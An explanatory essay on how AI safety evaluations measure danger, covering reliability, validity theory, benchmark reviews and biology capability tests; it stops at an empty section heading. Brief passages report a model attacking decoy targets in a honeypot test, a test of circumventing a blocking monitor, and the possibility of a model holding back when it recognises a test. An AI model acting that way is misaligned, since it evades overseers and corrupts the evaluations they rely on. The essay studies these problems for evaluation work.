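# Accurately Measuring the Wrong Thing in AI Safety Evaluations

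## Accuracy, reliability and validity in AI safety tests

An AI safety evaluation is a test that developers, governments or outside researchers run to find out whether an AI system could or would cause serious harm. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text and, when connected to software tools, carry out tasks on a computer. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. A test can give the same score on every run, to within a fraction of a percentage point, and still be poor evidence about the danger it was built to assess. Specialists in psychological and educational testing have long treated accuracy, reliability and validity as separate properties of a test. AI researchers have since borrowed their methods. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites Jacobs and Wallach's 2021 work on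 measuring fairness and a growing literature that followed it.

### The parts and kinds of safety evaluation

Evaluators give the model a set of prompts or tasks, and it responds to each with text or a series of actions. A scorer then turns each response into a verdict. The scorer may be an answer key or a human grader, but very often it is another language model (a judge model) that applies a rubric and a threshold for what counts as a failure. The evaluators combine the verdicts into a score, usually a percentage. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a virology test of 322 questions, each with four to ten statements about a laboratory problem. A response earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. A more lenient rule would give a different score from the same responses.

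Such tests differ in what they are meant to find out. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A safeguard evaluation tests whether protections such as refusal training hold up against people who try to get around them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, has results of all these sorts for one model:

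- On ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%.
- In a "honeypot" test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure, which the models had no business attacking. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none.
- On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's refusal training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%.

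Conditions that suit one kind of test can spoil another. A jailbreak test measures whether the model refuses, but in a capability test, refusals hide what the model can do. For that reason, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports several biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without its harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic also ran tests that were not automated, in which specialists worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources alone. The biology experts' median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

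### How scores reach release decisions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual evaluation procedure into four steps. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do them, and, if it can, trigger some action such as withholding the release. Developers publish much of this in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI compared Astra's scores on four biology tests with "indicative thresholds", mostly taken from the performance of human experts. Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI gave it a precautionary "High" rating, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, the evidence led OpenAI to give its first "Critical" rating, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and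 release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections. Anthropic offers one model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the safeguards on Fable allow the company to make it available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Turning scores into a rating takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic publishes numerical marks for some individual tests, but it defines its second biological threshold in words, as the ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that the numbers rise with each model and that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold, though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. Lawmakers are beginning to use scores too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*,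 point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

### Measured quantity and target property

The measured quantity is what the test procedure defines and counts, such as the share of 400 prompts that a model refuses or the share of 322 virology questions that it answers completely. The target property is what the evaluator wants to know about the system, such as its ability to help someone make a weapon. Sometimes the two are the same, but more often the target is a construct, a property like harmlessness that nobody can observe directly, so evaluators have to infer it from behaviour.

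A result in OpenAI's system card shows how much the choice of measured quantity can matter. A test of hard-to-acquire laboratory knowledge has 60 multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI uses an expert consensus score of 80% as its threshold. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90.00%. Both scores are correct summaries of the same responses, yet they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Neither quite measures how many of the questions Astra could have answered, which is what OpenAI wanted to know. OpenAI treats the higher score as a cautious upper bound, which is reasonable when underrating a model is a worse mistake than overrating it.

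Developers sometimes conclude that what a test measures is too far from what it was meant to measure. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that evade the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies. The automatic grading may pass designs that would never yield a working virus and fail some approaches that would, so Anthropic doubts that the scores are meaningful proxies for biological viability. In a test of political influence campaigns, the helpful-only model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the model was persuading simulated people.

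According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), benchmark scores shape pre-deployment evaluations and procurement guidelines, but researchers rarely audit what the scores measure. The review *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 79 of the benchmarks it covered (38%) explicitly based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, an external regulation or a societal standard.

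### Accuracy

Accuracy is how close a reported score is to the true value of the measured quantity. Suppose a model refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful prompts. If the prompts are a random draw from a larger pool, the refusal rate of 97% has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0106,

or about one percentage point either way. With 100,000 prompts the margin shrinks to about a tenth of a point, because multiplying the number of prompts by a hundred divides the margin by ten. Neither figure gives any indication of how much harm the model would do. The count gives a request for an insult the same weight as a request for a pathogen, and whether refusals are a fair proxy for harmlessness at all is a separate question. The rate also belongs to its pool of prompts. OpenAI built some of its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error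 rates do not represent average use.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation from sampling prompts. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the prompts in the pool and answers the other 5%, and the judge model mistakes two in every five of those answers for refusals. The reported score will then centre on 97%. With 100,000 prompts, the margin of error will be a tenth of a point, but the score will still be about two points too high. The margin also leaves out mistakes in running a test. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration.

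Published work often omits even the simple part of this arithmetic. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*).

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent scores are when someone repeats the test or replaces its items with equivalent ones. It also includes agreement among graders. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this agreement as consistency in scoring, separate from whether the test measures what it is supposed to.

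Two models swapped places on a virology test when Anthropic updated its software for the test to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard differences of this size as meaningful, and both models stayed far above the human expert average of 0.221. The test is evidently reliable enough to support the claim that these models beat the average expert on its questions, but not a claim about which model is better.

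### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a claim drawn from a test score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that, under this definition, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. This view is widely held, though not every theorist agrees with it. Its practical advantage is that a test may still support a modest claim when it cannot support a grand one.

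Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its scores are fairly good evidence that it will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since Olympiad problems often draw on similar techniques. The same scores are weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because human reasoning involves common sense and adaptability that the problems hardly test. The wider the gap between what evaluators measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need.

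The same holds for a whole collection of tests. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 public benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU AI Act. None of the questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so even high scores on those benchmarks could not support the claim that a model would stay under control. Developers' own tests do cover some of these capabilities. For example, OpenAI tested whether Astra would try to get around a second model that had just blocked one of its commands, and found no attempts. The company adds that this result does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

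### The classical error model

Test theory has a simple model of how unreliable scores behave:

observed score = true score + error.

The true score is the average that a system would get over endless repetitions of the test. The error is whatever pushes a single run above or below that average, such as the choice of items, the randomness in a model's responses or a grader's bad day. The model assumes that errors average out to zero and have no connection with the true scores. The variance of the observed scores across a group of systems (the usual measure of their spread) is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, and reliability is the true part's share of the total:

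reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores.

A "true score" is only a stable average on a particular test, including any steady bias in the items or the scorer. The name is unfortunate because it sounds like the truth about the target property.

Error also hides relationships. A correlation, written r, is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Random error in two sets of scores does not change how they vary together, but it widens the spread of each, and r is the first of these divided by the second. Hence the rule:

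observed r = true r × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other).

Suppose the true scores on a hacking test correlate at 0.80 with the damage that models do in realistic exercises, and that the reliabilities are 0.70 for the test and 0.60 for the exercises. The evaluators will observe a correlation of 0.80 × √(0.70 × 0.60), or about 0.52. Low reliability can therefore make a good test look mediocre. No score can correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability.

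Reliability in this sense depends on which systems are being compared. If errors have a standard deviation of one point and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of ten, reliability is 100/101, or 0.99. If later models improve until their true scores have a standard deviation of only one point, reliability drops to 0.50, even though the test has not changed. This happens when a test becomes saturated, meaning that nearly all current models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. On one version of OpenAI's health benchmark, five recent models scored between 95.1 and 95.6. OpenAI has also withdrawn some older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because they were saturated, and it suspects that two of the three biology tests on which Astra passed the threshold are saturated too. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, not only safety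 tests, that found high or very high saturation in 29. Saturation makes a small difference in scores weaker evidence of a real difference between models, though they add that it does not prove a benchmark invalid.

### A reliable score with little connection to its target

In a hypothetical safety test given to a large group of models, 9% of the variance in scores comes from the target property, 86% from some other stable trait of the models, and 5% from noise. The three sources are unrelated to one another. The total variance is 100, so the standard deviation is 10.

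The stable part of the variance is 9 + 86 = 95 out of 100, so the reliability is 0.95, which most testers would consider very good. The correlation between the scores and the target property is the square root of the target's share of the variance, √0.09 = 0.30.

Doubling the number of items, with new items of the same kind, halves the noise variance from 5 to 2.5. The other two components stay the same because the new items pick up the same mixture as the old ones. The total variance is now 97.5, so the reliability rises to 95/97.5, or about 0.974, and the correlation with the target rises to √(9/97.5), or about 0.304. Adding more such items indefinitely would bring the noise variance towards zero, and the correlation would approach but not exceed √(9/95), or about 0.308.

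If all the components are normally distributed, two runs of the original test will rank a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 90% of the time. The higher-scoring model will have more of the target property about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The 86% figure is made up, but there are real candidates for the other stable trait. One is general capability, the overall ability that makes a model's scores on many tests rise together. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* cites a finding by Ren and colleagues that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. In capability tests, the other trait can be a trained habit of refusing.

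Contamination, where test material has leaked into a model's training data, probably belongs here too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists it among the problems that affect the reliability of benchmarks. Under the classical model, that classification seems wrong, at least when a language model has memorised the answers, because it will repeat them on every run and its scores will be very consistent. OpenAI worried that contamination might explain Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Running the same test again would not have settled the question, so the company built a new version from 20 software flaws made public more recently.

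A noisier test can measure the target better. Suppose that 40% of the variance in another test's scores comes from the target, 10% from some other stable trait and 50% from noise. Its reliability is only 0.50, but its correlation with the target is √0.40, or about 0.63, more than twice that of the test with a reliability of 0.95. Doubling its number of items would raise the correlation to about 0.73. Reliability limits how valid a test can be but does not make it valid, so an evaluator who knows only that a test's scores are repeatable cannot tell which of these two tests it resembles.

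## What makes a test a measure of a property

Evaluators can't observe variance shares like those in the two invented tests above. They have to use scores and whatever other evidence they can collect to argue that the test measures the property they care about. Psychologists have had the same problem with intelligence and anxiety for about a century, and they still disagree over what such an argument must establish.

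### Content, criterion and construct evidence

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by committee members Cronbach and Meehl, sets out the kinds of evidence involved.

Content evidence shows that a test's items fairly sample a domain the tester has defined. A hacking test has content evidence if its tasks cover the stages of a real attack, including those that are awkward to grade. Criterion evidence is a correlation between test scores and an outcome outside the test, called the criterion. It is predictive if the outcome comes later and concurrent if the tester records both at about the same time. Someone who only wants to predict the criterion can ignore what the test involves. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does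 not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something he does care about.

Construct evidence is necessary when no domain or outcome fully defines the property. It is evidence about why scores differ. Models might do well on the hacking test because they are good at hacking, or because they are used to the test's command format.

### A network of expected relations

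Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might equally well measure academic ambition. Further results can decide between the two. In the example, they favor anxiety, because the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but only negligibly with social class and career aims.

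Cronbach and Meehl call such a web of expected relations a nomological network. It connects the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to observations. The more closely the scores match the network's predictions, including predictions of no correlation, the stronger the case that the test measures the construct. The effects of interventions are also evidence. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test may well measure intellectual ability, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure of that ability.

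Validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes estimate upper and lower bounds for it. Suppose creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, this tentatively suggests that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%. Researchers could apply the same method to a safety test by replacing arithmetic with general capability. This would work only if the property being tested is by definition unrelated to capability, which is plausible for honesty but not for hacking skill.

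All this depends on people accepting roughly the same network. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Salaudeen and colleagues think that no explicit network of this kind exists yet for AI.

### Judgement, argument and cause

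Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service argued in *Validity* (1987) that there is only one type of validity, construct validity, which needs several lines of evidence. His 1989 definition, which the US National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB) quotes in part, makes validity a judgement about how well evidence and theory support "inferences and actions based on test scores". Because the definition covers actions, the consequences of using a test are part of its validity. Suppose that developers train their models to do well on a refusal benchmark, and the models start turning away people who ask how to help a suicidal friend. For Messick, this would count against the validity of using the scores in that way. Shepard (2016) also holds that a validity study can examine both the intended and the unintended effects of a test.

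Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned the judgement into a procedure. The evaluator writes out the argument that leads from the responses to the proposed interpretation and use, then checks each inference and its assumptions. Brennan (2013), in a commentary on Kane, lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For a biology test, these might run as follows:

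- **Scoring:** the judge model's verdicts on the responses are right.
- **Generalisation:** the model would score about the same on other questions of this kind.
- **Extrapolation:** a model that answers such questions can also help someone in a laboratory.
- **Decision:** above a certain score, the developer should withhold the model.

A weak step in the argument undermines only the conclusions that depend on it. A model may be as knowledgeable as its score suggests even if the decision rule is bad, so a sound interpretation of a score does not justify every use of it. Kane also observes that ambitious claims, such as those about constructs, tend to be more useful than modest ones but are harder to support.

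Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give a much simpler account in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because temperature is real and changes in it move the mercury. On this account, correlations with other things are irrelevant, and researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, says that Borsboom treats validity as a property of instruments, while Messick treats it as a property of inferences. In another paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separate what validity means from how anyone could know that a test is valid, and treat the proper use of scores as an ethical matter.

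*The end of construct validity* raises another objection to the accounts that define validity by evidence. Chemists once believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then interpretations of phlogiston measurements were valid until the theory collapsed, even though phlogiston never existed. Much of this difficulty goes away if we separate how well a claim is supported from whether it is true. A diagnosis, for example, can be well supported and still be wrong. Evaluators can report only how strong their evidence is, and Borsboom's two conditions describe well what they need evidence for when they say that a test measures a dangerous skill.

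### Two tests with the same correlation

Suppose an evaluator gives two tests to a large group of models and later records how much damage each model does in realistic exercises. Scores on one test, the skill test, depend on hacking skill, and scores on the other, the general test, depend on general capability. More capable models tend to be better at hacking, so models that score higher on either test tend to do more damage. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, which suggests that the general test is plausible.

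Let every quantity be in standard deviations from the group's average, with these causal links:

- hacking skill = 0.75 × general capability + other influences
- damage = 0.80 × hacking skill + other influences
- skill-test score = 0.60 × hacking skill + other influences
- general-test score = 0.80 × general capability + other influences

If the other influences are unrelated to one another and to general capability, the correlation between two quantities is the product of the numbers along the path between them. The skill test correlates with damage at 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, and the general test at 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.48. Both tests correlate with hacking skill at 0.60, so comparing them against even a perfect measure of that skill would not distinguish them. They differ in their correlation with general capability, which is 0.45 for the skill test and 0.80 for the general test.

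Now a developer takes a model that is well above average in both respects and removes the hacking skill alone. The expected values change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Hacking skill | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Skill-test score | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| General-test score | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Damage | +1.6 | −1.6 |

The general test now gives a false alarm. The reverse case is more worrying. If someone trains an average model only on hacking, its skill-test score and the damage both go up, but the general test gives no warning.

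On Borsboom's account, only the skill test was ever a valid measure of hacking skill, regardless of how well either test correlated with damage. The developer's intervention only revealed this difference. Researchers have since tested Borsboom's causal condition on data from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

Cronbach and Meehl would have been suspicious before the intervention, because a correlation of 0.80 with general capability is high for a test that is supposed to measure something more specific. They would treat the intervention as stronger evidence. The general test would then fail as a measure of hacking skill, though it could remain in the network as a measure of general capability.

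Kane's verdict would depend on what the scores are used to claim. Both tests give equal support to the claim that, among models like these, higher scorers do more damage on average. But using the general test to make a forecast for the altered model also requires assuming that hacking skill still goes along with general capability, and the two no longer go together in this model because the developer has removed the skill. Messick would make the same criticism and would also consider the effects of using the test. A regulator who relied on the general test would give the developer no credit for removing the skill, and the developer's surest way to get a safer-looking score would be to make the model less capable at everything.

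On all four accounts, the skill test is better for supporting claims about hacking skill. They differ on whether the general test was ever a good test of it. Kane's answer is more useful for screening hundreds of unmodified models cheaply. But developers frequently modify their models, often in response to test results, and then the cause of the scores matters a great deal.

### Applying the accounts to "harmlessness"

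Hacking skill is at least fairly easy to recognise. With harmlessness, people may not even be talking about the same property. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from the social sciences that separates four levels of measurement. For harmlessness they might look like this:

- **Background concept:** everything that people mean by the word, from avoiding insults to withholding weapons advice and not deleting a user's files.
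- **Systematised concept:** an explicit definition, with the behaviours that count and a rule for combining them. One version would cover only instructions that help someone to injure others.
- **Instrument:** the judge model or human graders, their rubric, and the procedure for adding up verdicts.
- **Measurement:** the resulting number, such as 97%.

The evaluator must also decide which population of prompts or responses to sample, and this determines how far the number generalises.

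Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. They choose particular groups, draw on research to identify linguistic patterns that demean them, such as comparisons to animals or a disease, and count how often those patterns occur. Someone might then point out that the patterns leave out common slurs. That is a fault in the definition, and better-trained graders would not fix it. Keeping the levels separate lets people with no technical background help debate the definitions. A doctor, for example, could object that a definition of harmlessness ignores the harm of refusing urgent medical questions.

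The framework allows a concept either to cause the observed behaviours or to be defined by them, but Borsboom's account requires the concept to cause them. If "harmlessness" is only a label for a collection of good behaviours, it does not cause any of them, and no test can be a valid measure of it in Borsboom's sense. A trained tendency to refuse weapons requests or to check before deleting files could still be a cause, which is a good reason to measure such tendencies separately.

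Salaudeen and colleagues start from whether a claim is about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, or a construct, because that determines which evidence matters most. "The model refuses 97% of prompts like these" is about the criterion that the test measured, so it mainly requires a representative set of prompts and some assurance that the result holds in other conditions. "The model will refuse more harmful requests from real users than its predecessor did" is about a different criterion, so the evaluator should check whether earlier test scores predicted refusals in actual use.

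"The model is harmless" is a claim about a construct and needs much more evidence. The test items should group together as the theory of harmlessness predicts. The scores should agree with other measures of harmlessness (convergent evidence) and should not simply track another property, such as general capability (discriminant evidence).

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how benchmark designers deal with these questions. The review began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each benchmark, they recorded the property it was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring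 and the claims its designers made.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property. The reviewers considered 52.2% of these definitions widely agreed, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. They considered the rest contested, and gave "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2%) compared the results with another benchmark of a similar property.

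Items were often chosen for convenience, and 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so good scores do not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

The review's percentages are approximate, because when second reviewers went through 46 of the papers, the average agreement was only 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample covers benchmarks of all kinds, with alignment accounting for only 8.1%, and leaves out the tests that developers build for themselves.

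In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which first appeared in January 2026, Yu and colleagues coded 210 safety benchmarks by which risks they covered, how they quantified harm and how their scores were linked to the world. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only for known types of risk with predetermined triggers, and 143 (68%) used isolated, single-turn exchanges. In 166 (79%), the main or only result was a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their distinctions. Yu and colleagues advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

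Their main point about validity is that a safety score is a proxy of a proxy. Designers first turn safety into a set of prompts or scenarios, then turn the model's responses into a number, and something can get lost at each step. For example, halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

As a partial remedy, they suggest weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request:

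calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of prompts for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of requests and sexual content for 5.93%. Multiplying each failure rate by the category's share of requests gives calibrated frequencies of 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011 for self-harm and 0.152 × 0.0593 = 0.0090 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. Yu and colleagues print 0.0012 for sexual content, which does not follow from their formula, and their figure for violence has a similar error. The calibrated frequency is still a proxy, because it counts answered requests regardless of their consequences, and calculating it requires assuming that the model refuses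 real requests as often as test prompts.

Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark about American teenagers' mental health. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5%, in scenarios involving suicide attempts. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. The failure rate is better for comparing how the models respond, but the burden is better for deciding where improvements would help the most people.

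### Whether prediction is enough

A regulator might reasonably argue that if a score reliably predicts harm, it doesn't matter whether harmlessness exists or what exactly the test measures. This view is old. Cronbach and Meehl were responding to the psychologist Anastasi, who had dismissed as "pure speculation" any claim that a test measures more than its criterion. Salaudeen and colleagues describe a milder version, due to Lissitz and Samuelsen, in which people can use Olympiad scores to predict scores on linear algebra questions, provided the predictions are reliable, without agreeing on what mathematical reasoning is.

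For some purposes, such as forecasting next month's abuse reports for a model it won't change, a company needs little more than a good correlation. But nobody has a large sample of AI-assisted epidemics to correlate with test scores. For the gravest harms, evaluators have to use a substitute criterion, such as expert ratings, which may be no better than the test. People once judged temperature by touch, and an early thermometer was credible because it roughly agreed with them. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, the thermometer later replaced touch as the standard because it proved more consistent and fitted better with the rest of physics. Had people treated touch as the final criterion, they would have counted every disagreement as an error in the thermometer.

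The forecast must also hold for new models, including ones that developers have altered because of earlier scores. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about counsellors, who usually have to predict a person's behaviour in situations where no one has measured a correlation. The two hacking tests in the example had the same past correlation, 0.48, so the evaluator could not tell which forecast would still hold after the skill was removed without knowing what caused the scores.

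## From a capability test score to a claim about danger

When a model does badly on a dangerous-capability evaluation, developers and regulators usually conclude that it cannot yet help anyone cause the harm. When it does well, they usually conclude that the danger has risen. Both conclusions are extrapolations in Kane's sense, and both need premises that no score can establish.

### Ruling a danger out

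The argument from a low score runs as follows:

1. The model fails the test.
2. The test covers a step that the harm requires.
3. The evaluators pushed the model to its best performance.
4. Therefore the model cannot enable the harm.

Suppose the test requires a model to diagnose why a virus culture in a laboratory has died. This problem is common when growing viruses, and a model that cannot diagnose it cannot help a novice solve it, however well it answers other questions. The test can show this without closely resembling an attack. It can leave out the equipment and the months of repetition, because a model that fails the easy version of a step will presumably fail the hard version too.

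The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises, though. A trained virologist could diagnose the dead culture herself and use the model for another part of the work. A low score therefore rules out help only for people who would depend on the model for the tested step. Evaluators who worry about anyone else also have to test the other steps.

In practice, the premise about best performance is the hardest to defend. A score depends on the tools, instructions and number of attempts that the evaluators allowed, and people outside the company may find a better combination. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, counting one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. On part of another research test, RE-Bench, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6. The outside evaluator METR had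 already got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic says the two scores are not directly comparable. A model that recognises a test and holds back would also make this premise false.

### Ruling a danger in

The argument from a high score looks similar but asks for more:

1. The model passes the test.
2. The tested skill is the bottleneck, meaning the thing that has so far stopped people from causing the harm.
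3. Those people can draw on the skill. They can get access to the model, get past its safeguards and put its answers into practice.
4. Therefore the danger has risen.

The score supplies only the first premise. To establish the second, someone has to study how past attempts failed and what the work involves. The third depends on the users and the safeguards.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the two arguments are. Before testing a new model, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in the sense that it could get a novice through the whole task. Dangerous models pass the test 99% of the time, because it covers something they must be able to do. Harmless models pass 60% of the time, because there is more to the task than the test. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

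after a failure: (0.20 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 0.6%

after a pass: (0.20 × 0.99) / (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 29%.

Passing a capability test is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous, while failing one almost rules out danger, provided the testing was good. If poor prompting causes one in five dangerous models to fail, a model that fails still has about an 11% chance of being dangerous.

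When a test is saturated, nearly every model passes, so evaluators lose the stronger argument, which reasons from failure. The passes carry almost no information. If harmless models pass 98% of the time, a pass raises the evaluator's estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 20.2%. Saturation doesn't show that models have become dangerous, but it means the test no longer provides evidence that they aren't.

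### A chain of four steps

Suppose an attack has four steps. Each number below is a person's chance of completing a step after completing the ones before it, and the product of the four is their chance of completing the attack. The numbers are made up.

| | Find a method | Get materials | Make the agent | Release it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3.0% |
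| AI helps only with the method | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 5.7% |
| AI helps only with the making | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 9.0% |
| AI helps with everything | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 48.6% |

If an evaluator tests only whether people can find a method with the model's help, the model in the second row scores 0.95, close to the maximum. But it raises the overall chance of success by less than three percentage points, and even a model that made this step certain would raise that chance only to 6%. The model in the last row also scores 0.95, though success is more than eight times as likely with it as with the second-row model. The model that helps only with the making scores 0.50, no better than having no AI, so the evaluator might wrongly clear it.

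A rise from 3.0% to 5.7% nearly doubles the chance of a catastrophe. The table also covers only one attempt by one person, and a model that makes planning easier may lead more people to try. If twice as many do, the expected number of successes is 3.8 times what it was. But the people who complete the first step only with the model's help may be worse than average at the remaining steps, which would bring the overall chance below 5.7%.

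Without any AI, someone who gets two independent tries at each step has about an 18% chance of succeeding overall. In real laboratory work, a second try helps much more if the person knows why the first one failed, which is a good reason to test whether models can troubleshoot.

### Three biology tests

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, the 322-question test on which OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra. The questions are about troubleshooting complicated virology procedures, and many include an image. The writers aimed for practical questions whose answers are not on the internet, and often for ones that draw on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. The experts who averaged only 22% had internet access and answered questions in their own specialties.

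LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful assistant in a biology laboratory. Its multiple-choice questions cover reading figures, working with DNA and protein sequences, planning cloning experiments and spotting errors that the designers put into published protocols.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its designers wanted it to help researchers develop ways of making models "unlearn" that knowledge, so they had less reason to make the questions resemble laboratory work.

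Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider the virology test by far the most informative of the three. They think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. It is unclear whether the errors planted in the LAB-Bench protocols are like the ones people really make, and an attacker could simply look up the correct version. Of the steps in the example, WMDP covers part of finding a method, while the virology test also touches on making the agent, at least the part that someone can put into words.

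A test can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before any model reaches 100%. When Ho and Berg were writing in June 2025, models had largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP but not the virology test. Anthropic's more recent models still get only a little over half of the virology test right. But a low score on it was reassuring because the questions were hard even for experts, and a score more than twice the expert average gives no such reassurance.

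### What eight companies published

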